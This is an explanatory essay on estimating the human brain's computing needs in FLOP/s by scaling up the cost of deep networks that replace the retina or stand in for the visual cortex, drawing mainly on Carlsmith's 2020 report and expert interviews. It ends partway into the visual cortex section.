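# Estimating the brain's computing needs by replacing neural circuits with deep networks

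## What the functional method measures and how the calculation works

The functional method estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. It starts from a part of the nervous system whose job an artificial neural network can already do, at least roughly. One then counts the arithmetic the network needs, works out what fraction of the brain that part makes up, and scales up the arithmetic to match. If a network can do the work of a thousandth of the brain, a thousand times its arithmetic should be about enough for the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec published such an estimate in 1988, based on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Later versions have used the visual cortex, speech recognition and translation.

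The functional method existed before it had that name. Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested the terms "functional method" and "mechanistic method". Carlsmith (2020) adopted both in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the same organisation and still the main source on the subject. Amodei's arguments prompted the study, but its conclusions are Carlsmith's own.

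### The question and the unit

Carlsmith asks how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a randomly chosen paper submitted to *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as an average peer reviewer's. He leaves aside whether the machine would be conscious or work the way the brain does. The estimates also assume that the right software is available, which is a large assumption because even a fast enough computer could not perform these tasks without it.

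The functional method measures computation in floating point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form much like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating point operations per second. For large quantities, 1e9 means a billion and 1e15 means a one followed by fifteen zeros. The method assumes only that enough arithmetic could reproduce what neurons achieve, whether or not neurons do arithmetic themselves.

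Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a stored weight and adding the product to a running total. Each of these multiply-adds counts as two FLOPs here. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, also count two, as chip manufacturers do, but had to double the figures from computer vision papers, where each multiply-add is counted as one. Many of the numbers inside a network are zero, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to the total. Carlsmith cites a white paper from the chip maker Cerebras that puts the share of these wasted multiplications at 50 to 98% on ordinary hardware, so leaving them out could reduce a network's FLOP count by a factor of two to fifty. His figures for vision networks include them, but his estimates from neurons and synapses do not, which makes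 the functional estimates somewhat higher by comparison.

A forward pass is one run of a trained network from input to output, such as from a picture to a label. The number of operations it takes depends on the input as well as the network, since a higher-resolution picture takes more operations. A published result may also rely on more than one pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, averaged its predictions from ten different crops of each picture, but papers usually report the operations for a single pass. Desislavov and colleagues warn that pairing the ten-crop accuracy with the single-pass count understates the computation by a factor of ten.

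Training, the separate process that sets a network's weights, takes far more computation than running the network once. ResNet-152, another image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. The functional method uses only the first figure. Training the same network on more pictures adds to the training total but doesn't change the computation needed for each later classification. A typical image classifier's weights stay fixed once training ends, but the brain keeps learning while it works, so its learning can't be separated as cleanly from its other computation.

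FLOP/s also doesn't measure memory or how fast a machine can move data. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, notes of conversations with a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that much of the brain's hardware exists to store and retrieve memories. Carlsmith assumes that memory and data-transfer speed are plentiful, so a computer could meet his FLOP/s estimates and still have too little of either to perform the brain's tasks.

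### From the eye to the cortex

The brain has about 1e11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. They connect at 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions where a spike in one neuron influences the next. Most functional estimates concern vision, which begins when light falls on about 1e8 photoreceptor cells in the retina. After some processing in the retina, its output neurons, about a million retinal ganglion cells, send spikes down the optic nerve. The signals pass through a relay station, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to lines and edges at particular angles. Later areas include V2, V4 (which on the traditional view picks out colours and curves) and, late in the sequence, the inferior temporal cortex. This one-way sequence is a simplification, since cortical areas are highly interconnected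 and V1 in mice responds to the animal's own movements as well as to what it sees.

### The formula

Carlsmith sets out his visual cortex calculation in a table. As an equation it comes to

**B = (F × r × g) / (p × s)**

where B is the estimate for the whole brain in FLOP/s. The top line is the running cost of a network that does its task as well as people do. The bottom line is the fraction of the brain for which that network can substitute. To see the terms at work, take an invented network that names materials by touch, as a stand-in for part of a cortical region that handles signals from the fingertips.

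| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOPs per forward pass | 2e9 |
| r | Runs per second | 5 |
| g, the performance multiplier | Factor by which the running cost must grow for the network to match people at its task | 10 |
| s, the region share | Fraction of the whole brain that the region makes up | 2% |
| p, the coverage share | Fraction of the region's information processing that the network's task represents | 5% |

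The network uses 2e9 × 5 = 1e10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10 to bring it up to human performance gives 1e11 FLOP/s. The network covers 5% of 2% of the brain, or one thousandth, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e14 FLOP/s. If the coverage share were 0.5% instead of 5% and the multiplier 100 instead of 10, the estimate would be 1e16 FLOP/s, a hundred times higher, even though nothing measurable about the network would have changed.

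F is easy to calculate once the counting conventions are settled. The run rate r comes from human performance. People can recognise about ten images a second, so a network replacing that ability has to run ten times a second. The region share s depends on whether the brain is measured by neurons, volume, energy use or synapses. The cortex holds about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, under a fifth, but accounts for a larger share of its volume, energy use and synapses. Measuring by neurons therefore makes a typical cortical region a smaller share of the brain, which raises the estimate for the whole brain.

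The coverage share p is harder to estimate, because every part of the visual cortex does more than identify objects. Carlsmith suggests that the share of spikes or signalling energy that a task drives might be a loose guide. If a network replaces everything a region does, as is the aim with the retina, p is 1.

Both p and g describe ways in which the network falls short, so they are easy to confuse. Tasks the network does not do at all lower p, while tasks it does worse than people raise g. If the touch network cannot sense heat, that lowers p, and if it keeps mistaking wet wool for felt, that raises g. Either correction makes B larger, so entering the same failing under both would count it twice. Some failings could go under either one. For example, the usual test for image classifiers has 1,000 categories, and people can plausibly tell apart more than 10,000. One could count the missing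 categories as tasks the network does not do, but Carlsmith treats them as a shortfall in performance, which is fine as long as they are counted only once.

Dividing by p × s also assumes that replacing any part of the brain takes about as much computing power, for its size, as replacing the part under study. This can be badly wrong. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP, so applying the functional method to mental arithmetic would imply that the whole brain needs almost no computing power. Carlsmith, who gives this example, replies that the brain was never optimised for arithmetic, and that spotting predators and food is a better test of what it can do. This is a good reason to start from vision, but it doesn't settle whether planning a journey takes as much computing power per neuron as seeing one's way across a room.

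*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), which influenced Amodei's thinking on vision networks, does the same calculation by comparing two fractions. It takes a hypothetical machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s and compares the fraction of the machine that a task needs with the fraction of the brain that does something comparable. The upgraded touch network needs a ten-thousandth of the machine and replaces a thousandth of the brain. The machine therefore has ten times the brain's capacity, which puts B at 1e14 FLOP/s.

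### Two kinds of replacement network

A task-trained network learns to do a job, such as naming the object in a picture. It succeeds if it does the job as well as people do, even if it works differently and makes different mistakes. To train a response-predicting network, researchers show an animal pictures or film, record the spikes from its neurons, and train the network to predict that activity from the same images. This network succeeds if its predictions closely match the recordings.

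That match is usually scored as the percentage of explainable variance that the model predicts. A neuron does not respond identically when the same picture is shown twice, and a model given only the picture cannot predict the difference. Explainable variance is the part of the variance in the neuron's activity that repeats when the pictures are shown again. If 40% of the variance is explainable and a model predicts half of that, the model scores 50%, although it accounts for only 20% of the total variance.

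Researchers can also score a task-trained network this way, by using its internal features to predict the recordings. Carlsmith reports that Cadena and colleagues tested both kinds of network on monkey V1 in 2019. A model based on features from a network trained to classify images explained 51.6% of the explainable variance, and a three-layer network trained directly on the recordings explained 49.8%.

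The choice affects the formula. With a task-trained network, someone has to decide what the brain region is for. In the Open Philanthropy notes, Marblestone does not think it obvious that the visual cortex does something like object detection. A response-predicting network avoids this problem by copying whatever the neurons put out, so p can be close to 1 for those cells, at least with the kinds of images the animals saw. But it may use a lot of arithmetic to reproduce details of spiking that don't affect anything the animal can do. Carlsmith suspects that this explains part of the gap between Moravec's retina figure and the much higher ones from recent networks.

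### How the mechanistic method differs

The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses directly. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises a version in which each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, which over 1e14 to 1e15 synapses gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs for each, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. It is hard to know which biological details a model can leave out, such as slow chemical signals, computation in a neuron's branches, and the brain's many non-neuronal cells. The functional method avoids this problem, because a network that does the retina's job is enough to replace the retina, whatever the chemistry inside it. But it requires knowing what a region does and how much of the brain's work that represents, which neuroscientists mostly do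 not know outside the sensory and motor periphery. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight for reasons like these. Because the two methods have different sources of error, rough agreement between them gives some support to their estimates.

### Enough, but perhaps far more than enough

B is an amount of compute that would be enough for the task, though it may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but we can't tell from the count whether a better design could use half as many. Artificial networks give good reason to expect better designs. According to Desislavov and colleagues, AlexNet used 1.42 billion FLOPs per picture in 2012 and labeled about 56% of pictures correctly on its first guess. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, uses 1.40 billion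 and gets 79.1% right. In 2012, an estimate that treated AlexNet's compute as the minimum needed for its accuracy would have been too high by an unknown amount.

There may be exceptions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, evidence about the brain would also be evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith does not pursue the idea.

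The formula also doesn't guarantee that B is enough for the whole brain. If the touch network's task is really 0.5% of what its region does, but we estimate 5%, then B is ten times too low, however wasteful the network is.

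## The retina: from edge detectors to networks that predict its signals

The retina is a good place to start because neuroscientists know what it is for. A machine that turned the same light into the same nerve signals would replace it completely, so the coverage share p is 1. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), the notes of one of Carlsmith's interviews, Meister, a biologist, contrasts the retina with the middle of the brain. For example, a researcher who records spikes in the hippocampus doesn't know which of their features matter to the animal and which are accidents of how the circuit works.

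When Carlsmith was writing, no artificial retina worked well enough to show directly how much computation a retina needs. Meister said that people with implants still couldn't read, but he attributed this to how the implants connect to the nerve fibres. An electrode on the retina stimulates many fibres at once, and nobody knows in advance which kinds of cell it will reach. Researchers generally think they could compute usable spikes if they could deliver them to the right fibres. The estimates therefore come from programs and networks that do the retina's processing outside the eye.

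### Edges and motion at ten frames a second

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, derives his figure in a few lines. Each of the million ganglion cells carries signals from its own small patch of the image. Moravec counts each signal as one detection, either of an edge (brightness that differs between neighbouring points) or of motion (brightness that changes from one moment to the next). Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection from video. He has the retina process ten images a second, because people can't tell separate frames apart at faster rates. The estimate is then

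**1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second**

He multiplied this by 100,000, his figure for how many times larger the brain is than the retina, and got 1e14 for the whole brain. He counted computer instructions rather than FLOPs, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected the robot vision figures to be accurate. The frame rate is more doubtful. Moravec noted in 1988 that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate would raise the retina's total to 5e9.

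A more serious problem is that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith takes several examples from a 2010 review by Tim Gollisch and Meister. Photoreceptors take time to respond, so the retina's signals about a moving object should lag behind it, but ganglion cells compensate by firing early along the object's path. If a light flashes regularly and then skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire a burst when the missing flash was due. The retina also works across light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, although a spiking neuron covers only about two. It also helps suppress the smearing of the image during saccades, when the eyes jump from one point to another.

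Moravec thought he could account for the physical details inside neurons automatically by comparing the whole retina's output with a program's. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers, he wrote that this covered every relevant mechanism "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". One such result came the next year, when Michael Berry and colleagues published evidence that the retina anticipates motion. Moravec had listed only two outputs, and his method works only if the list is complete.

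### Two networks that predict spikes

The alternative to edge detectors is a network trained on recordings from ganglion cells to predict their responses. Carlsmith uses two such networks, both trained on responses to natural scenes, which have proved harder to model than responses to the spots, flashes and moving bars used in older experiments.

One comes from the laboratory of Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford. Carlsmith worked from *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes*, a 2019 preprint by Niru Maheswaranathan, Lane McIntosh and colleagues. The 2023 journal version, *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, gives a fuller account. The team recorded ganglion cells from salamander retinas during a 50-minute sequence of natural images. A new image appeared every second and jittered 30 times a second to imitate the small movements eyes make while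 holding a gaze. For comparison, the team also trained networks on white noise (random patterns of light and dark).

The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its first layer has eight kinds of filter, each covering a patch of 15 by 15 pixels over the previous 400 milliseconds. A second layer combines the results using eight more kinds of filter, and a third adds up the second layer's outputs to predict each ganglion cell's firing rate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried other numbers of filters and chose eight per layer as the fewest that came close to the best performance.

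The network's predictions for scenes not used in training correlated at above 0.7 with the recorded responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings of the same scene correlated at about 0.8, so the network came close to the limit set by the cells' variability. Simpler models with a single filtering stage did substantially worse.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus described how much computation the network takes to run. Its input is 50 by 50 pixels at 40 points in time, 10 milliseconds apart.

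| Layer | Calculation | FLOPs per 10 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 | 1.87e8 |
| 2 | (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8 | 1.05e7 |
| 3, for each ganglion cell | 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 | 1.08e4 |

In the first layer, each filter multiplies 40 × 15 × 15 = 9,000 input values by weights and adds up the products, which takes 18,000 FLOPs, plus one for a threshold that cuts off negative values. The network repeats this at 36 × 36 positions for each of the eight filters. Predicting one ganglion cell takes 1.97e8 FLOPs per step, or 1.97e10 FLOP/s at 100 steps a second. The first layer accounts for 95% of this.

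Adding another ganglion cell only adds to the third layer, which is very cheap. The cost per cell therefore depends almost entirely on how many cells share the first two layers:

| Cells sharing the network | Network total (FLOP/s) | Per cell (FLOP/s) | For 1e6 cells (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97e10 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 1.97e10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 2.04e10 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24e10 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

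A typical experiment involves 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine scaling up to 676 cells, one for each position in the second layer, or to 2,500, one for each pixel of the input. Carlsmith uses 2,500, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 FLOP/s for the retina, but says he does not have a clear idea of how to choose the number. The estimate for the retina differs by a factor of about 2,000 between the top and bottom rows of the table, although both rows use the same network.

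Choosing 2,500 ganglion cells per network assumes one pixel of input for each cell, because 400 such networks would serve a million ganglion cells and take in a million pixels. But a human retina has about 5 million cones, the photoreceptors that work in bright light. Giving each cone its own pixel would take 2,000 networks with 500 ganglion cells each and raise the total to about 4e13 FLOP/s. The third layer needs about 1e6 FLOP/s per ganglion cell however many cells share the other two layers, so this design needs at least about 1e12 FLOP/s for a whole human retina.

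The second network was trained on data from primates, so in that respect it is closer to human vision. In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) predicted the spikes of parasol cells, a common kind of ganglion cell, in response to natural images. In their recurrent network, each layer receives its own output from the previous time step along with its new input, so the network can use earlier information without processing a long stretch of film at once. According to Carlsmith, it captured about 80% of the explainable variance. This figure can't be compared directly with the salamander network's 0.7, which is a correlation.

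The network has two layers of 50 units and runs in steps of 0.83 milliseconds. At each step the first layer takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and its own 50 previous outputs. The second takes in the first layer's 50 outputs and its own 50 previous ones. The cost of a step is

**(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550 multiply-adds**

or about 1.1e5 FLOPs. (Carlsmith's version leaves out the first layer's recurrent inputs, which makes no difference after rounding.) At 1,200 steps a second, the network needs about 1.3e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e8 and assigns the whole network to a single ganglion cell, which gives 1e14 for the retina.

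Assuming one cell per network may be too pessimistic, because Batty and colleagues designed their network so that many neurons share its features. If ten neighbouring cells could share a single run of the network, the retina's total would fall to about 1e13. But if the network has to run separately on each cell's patch of the image, sharing features reduces the training data needed, not the arithmetic. The assumption about how many cells share a run matters more than the network's design. With one cell per network, the convolutional model needs about 150 times as much computation as the recurrent one, but under Carlsmith's assumptions it needs about a tenth as much.

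Neither network could replace a human retina. Both take small black-and-white inputs and were trained on a narrow range of scenes, and Baccus's laboratory had hardly tested dim light or sudden changes between bright and dim. It also hadn't checked whether the model reproduces correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. Baccus expects the field would accept a model that reproduces these correlations and predicts each cell's responses as well as the cell's own repeated responses do. But he warns that the usual scores don't measure what a signal means, so a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes with almost no drop in its correlation coefficient.

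Experts disagreed about how far off a complete model was. Baccus thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were close, and that larger versions of his own small networks would probably be adequate. E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who works on artificial retinas and is one of Batty's co-authors, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020) that the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, and he thought even this might be too little data, since no experiment can show a retina every possible scene. Humans also have about 20 types of ganglion cell with very different functions, and some may be easier to model than others.

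### Retina models since 2020

Results in the 2023 journal article resolve some of the doubts about range. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took networks trained only on jittering natural images and showed them the artificial stimuli of earlier experiments. The networks anticipated the motion of a bar, fired together when the bar reversed direction, and produced a burst when a flash was omitted from a regular sequence, although the training images contained no moving objects or regular flashes. Networks trained on white noise did not produce this burst. The filter sizes in the article match those in Baccus's count, so the 2e10 FLOP/s already includes the computation for two of the functions that Moravec left out.

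Real ganglion cells can distinguish an object moving against its background from a shift of the whole scene, which happens when the eyes move. The original networks could not do this, but new ones that the team trained on films of swimming fish could. The networks' 400-millisecond window is also too short to capture slow changes such as gradual adaptation to contrast, so the same laboratory has begun to add slow synaptic dynamics to the three-layer design.

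Later work has covered more animals and more kinds of image. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) models how mouse ganglion cells respond to moving, coloured stimuli. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024) uses a network that captures the correlations in the cells' random variation, one of the gaps Baccus had named. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues model how primate ganglion cells respond to natural movies in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026).

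*Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* (2024) compared how well convolutional networks and simpler models predicted the same ganglion cells' responses to white noise and naturalistic movies. No type of model trained on one of these accurately predicted responses to the other, which is the least encouraging result for a universal retina model. A network that handled both might need to be bigger, which would raise the estimate. It might instead only need more varied training, as with the swimming fish, and then the estimate would not rise.

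So far there is little sign that the networks need to be much deeper. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, calls deep networks the most successful class of retina model to date. It reports that two layers are often enough to model how the retina combines light across space, but that natural scenes seem to need at least three, which Baccus's count already covers.

### Scaling up to the brain

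If we treat the networks as adequate, p and the performance multiplier g both equal 1, and the formula reduces to the compute needed to run the retina networks divided by the retina's share of the brain. Carlsmith measures that share in five ways. The factor in the table is the number of retinas that would make up one brain.

| Measure | Factor | From 1e9 (edges and motion) | From 1e13 (convolutional network) | From 1e14 (recurrent network) |
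|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Overall | 1e3 to 1e6 | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e16 to 1e19 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

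The results range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. This range is far too wide to use for choosing what hardware to buy, but some of the spread is avoidable.

The range for volume comes from disagreement about the retina's size. Moravec says it is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 figures Carlsmith also uses, gives 25 square centimetres and 0.16 millimetres. An eyeball about 24 millimetres across has a surface of about 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines most of the inside, so Sarpeshkar's area is somewhat too large and Moravec's is far too small. The true factor is probably much nearer 4,000 than 100,000, which would bring Moravec's estimate for the whole brain down from 1e14 to less than 1e13.

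In 1998, the researcher Anders Sandberg objected in the *Peer Commentary* that the volumes of the retina and the rest of the brain can't be compared because their tissue structures differ. He preferred to count neurons. With 1e11 to 1e12 neurons in the brain and 1e8 in the retina, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Using this smaller factor lowers Moravec's total to between 1e12 and 1e13, though Sandberg mistakenly said that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

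Sandberg had a separate reason to expect a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 1e8 columns of around 100 neurons, with each column connected to about 1% of the others. This gives 1e14 links and, at 100 spikes a second, 1e16 events per second. At one instruction per event, the total would be a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec rejected this estimate because it was mechanistic. He didn't think counting neural events was a useful way to measure computation, because circuits with the same number of events can differ hugely in what they achieve.

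He defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computation per cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computation as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

Moravec has the better case against counting neurons. On the figures in Carlsmith's table, the retina has about ten synapses per neuron and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000. Counting neurons would assign the same computation to a photoreceptor as to a large cortical cell with thousands of inputs. But the example also suggests that computation depends on the number of synapses, which would make counting synapses better than measuring volume. Counting synapses gives the highest scaling factors in the table, but the retina's count, about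 a billion, comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith could not find out where Sarpeshkar got it.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) uses chess to check his extrapolation. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3e12 instructions a second on a general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his 1e14 estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make him about equal to the machine. But Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so an estimate of 1e13 for the brain with an efficiency of one third would have fitted just as well.

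### How different is the cortex?

All five measures assume that brain tissue needs about as much computing power per unit as retinal tissue. In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec pointed out that vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. Drexler makes a similar assumption about activity per unit of volume. Moravec admitted that the retina may instead compute less, because light has to pass through it to reach the photoreceptors, and brain tissue that doesn't have to be transparent may have evolved better designs. Sandberg added that the cortex may compute more because it is a dense three-dimensional network, while the retina is a flat sheet.

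Baccus thought recurrence might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina run mostly one way, from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, but cortical regions send each other a lot of feedback. This feedback could cause oscillations in which a difference of one millisecond matters, and a model that works in steps of 10 milliseconds would blur it. Using one-millisecond steps would take ten times as much computation, though Baccus expected there would be ways to keep track of timing without modelling the biology in detail.

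A cortical neuron can also have tens of thousands of inputs, but scaling by synapses already accounts for these. Its branches may also do some processing. Meister said that modelling a large cortical cell as two simple neurons, one for each end, captures its behaviour fairly well and roughly doubles the computation. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five processing units per cell. Corrections of this size are small compared with the range in the table. Even a tenfold increase for timing and a fivefold increase for branches would together add less than two orders of magnitude.

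Learning is harder to quantify. Meister said researchers had looked in the retina for sophisticated forms of learning, such as storing images, and found none, though the brain does store images. Chichilnisky called the difference in plasticity "likely a quantitative rather than a qualitative difference", because plasticity takes a lot of resources and makes circuits more likely to malfunction, so it should evolve only where its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Baccus thought the known learning rules were simple enough to implement with little compute. If they are both wrong, the retina is a poor guide to the brain's computing needs, and Carlsmith cites its low plasticity as one reason even the network-based estimates could be too low.

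The retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, but none endorsed a particular number. Meister didn't think the retina was especially simple, since it probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was willing to scale up from it to get an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain, but he expected machines with human abilities to need less computation because they can use methods better suited to silicon. Baccus said "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computation to model as retinal ones, and thought a comparison by volume might work. Chichilnisky called the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for what neuroscientists will need to understand in the brain, though he admitted to a retina expert's bias. He was talking about how detailed a model has to be, not how many FLOP/s it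 needs, and he said the data on the retina were not in yet and would not be for a while.

### Why the networks cost so much more

Moravec allows each ganglion cell 1,000 calculations a second. The networks use ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much, partly because they update more often and partly because each update costs more:

| Model | Steps per second | Operations per cell per step | Operations per cell per second |
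|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection | 10 | 100 | 1e3 |
| Convolutional network, 2,500 cells | 100 | 9e4 | 9e6 |
| Recurrent network, one cell | 1,200 | 1.1e5 | 1.3e8 |

A program that looks for edges can work at ten frames a second, but a network needs faster updates to predict when a cell will spike. Some of that timing is probably useful to the animal. Ganglion cells respond sooner to a stronger flash, so the brain could read brightness from the delay, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that their network reproduces this effect. A program running at ten frames a second would lose this information, so Moravec's figure is probably too low, by a factor of ten or more if the brain uses timing as fine as the networks' steps.

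The thousandfold difference in computation per step is harder to explain. The functions that Moravec left out don't seem to need enough computation to account for it. Meister said that a model with three variables gets the retina's adaptation to light about 80% right, and that adaptation would probably be a small part of the computation. To study the burst after a missing flash, Maheswaranathan and colleagues reduced their network to three pathways with two layers, which still reproduced the burst's main features. Carlsmith also finds it surprising that the omitted functions would increase the computation by four or five orders of magnitude.

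The design of the networks is a more likely explanation. Every 10 milliseconds, the convolutional network applies its first-layer filters to 40 frames, 39 of which it already processed in the previous step. If each filter could be split into a spatial pattern and a temporal pattern, a computer could apply the spatial pattern to only the newest frame, then use the temporal pattern to combine the result with the 39 stored from earlier frames. Each filter position would take about 530 FLOPs instead of 18,000. A filter whose centre and surround follow different time courses would need two such pairs of patterns, but would still take 17 times fewer FLOPs than now. The present network clearly repeats a lot of work, but experiments would have to test whether the predictions would stay as accurate with split filters.

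The salamander network also seems wasteful compared with other systems. An image classifier of the kind used for visual cortex estimates takes in about 60 times as many values but, at ten images a second, uses about half as many FLOP/s, and it presumably detects edges as part of its processing. Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina, about 1e10 FLOP/s, falls between Moravec's and those based on the networks. He assumes at least one multiplication for each of a billion synapses, 12 times a second. Scaling this up by number of synapses gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain, which is within the mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17.

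Carlsmith treats the network-based results, 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, as weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than the mechanistic range. He gives them some weight partly because networks that imitate single cortical neurons also need a lot of compute, and both kinds of network may be capturing complexity that simpler models miss. But the compute the retina networks use depends on choices about input size and architecture that nobody had shown to be necessary. Baccus thought that a fairly small network would probably be enough for the retina, and that including some of the retina's real nonlinear mechanisms could simplify his own models.

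## The visual cortex: image classifiers as stand-ins

Unlike the retina, the visual cortex has no single output that a network could reproduce in full. Carlsmith therefore uses a network trained on one task the region helps with, naming the main object in a picture. Amodei suggested the comparison. The network does only a small part of what the region does, so Carlsmith has to guess the coverage share p, which was 1 for the retina. He also has to guess the performance multiplier g.

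### From one picture to FLOP/s

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) introduced eight image classifiers, B0 to B7. Tan and Le used an automated search to produce the smallest, then built the others from it by increasing the depth, width and picture resolution together. Carlsmith uses B2. Given five guesses per picture, B2 includes the right answer for 94.9% of the pictures in ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories. Carlsmith calls this roughly human-level, because a person who labelled a sample of these pictures also scored 94.9%. B2's first guess is right 80.1% of the time.

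Tan and Le list B2 at 1.0 billion FLOPs per picture, and Carlsmith uses that figure. Tan and Le don't say what they count as a FLOP, but in a footnote to a later paper, *EfficientDet*, Tan, Pang and Le (2019) explain that they count multiply-adds, as in the earlier paper. Desislavov and colleagues read the earlier paper the same way and double its figure for B1. A multiply-add is two operations, so B2 needs 2 billion FLOPs per picture, twice what Carlsmith assumed.

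The run rate r is ten pictures a second. The neuroscientist Won Mok Shim told Carlsmith that there is a fair amount of consensus on this rate for recognising images. At that rate, B2 needs 2e10 FLOP/s rather than Carlsmith's 1e10. The salamander retina network with 2,500 ganglion cells also needs about 2e10 FLOP/s.

This step takes its speed and its accuracy from different tasks. People recognise ten images a second, but they take much longer to choose an ImageNet label, and the 94.9% accuracy comes from slow, careful labelling. If a person spent a minute on each picture, r would be 600 times lower. Ten a second is still the better choice, because much of that minute presumably goes on remembering which of the 1,000 categories exist, which isn't vision. But that choice requires the network to classify ten images a second as accurately as people do when they label slowly and carefully.

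### How much of the brain is visual cortex?

The region share s is uncertain, even though anatomists can count neurons. Carlsmith starts from a 1995 estimate of 140 million V1 neurons per hemisphere, or about 3e8 in total. He suspects that this is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, because of newer counts in chimpanzees. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller et al., 2014) reports 675 million neurons in one chimpanzee's V1. Another group found 737 million in a single hemisphere, which suggests more than 1.4 billion for both. Human V1 presumably has more neurons than a chimpanzee's, so Carlsmith uses a range of 3e8 to 3e9, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons.

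The two chimpanzee counts differ by a factor of two. Miller and colleagues found that three counting techniques give matching results, provided researchers can identify the region accurately, so the counting itself probably doesn't explain the difference. It may come from where each group drew the edge of V1, or from differences between the animals.

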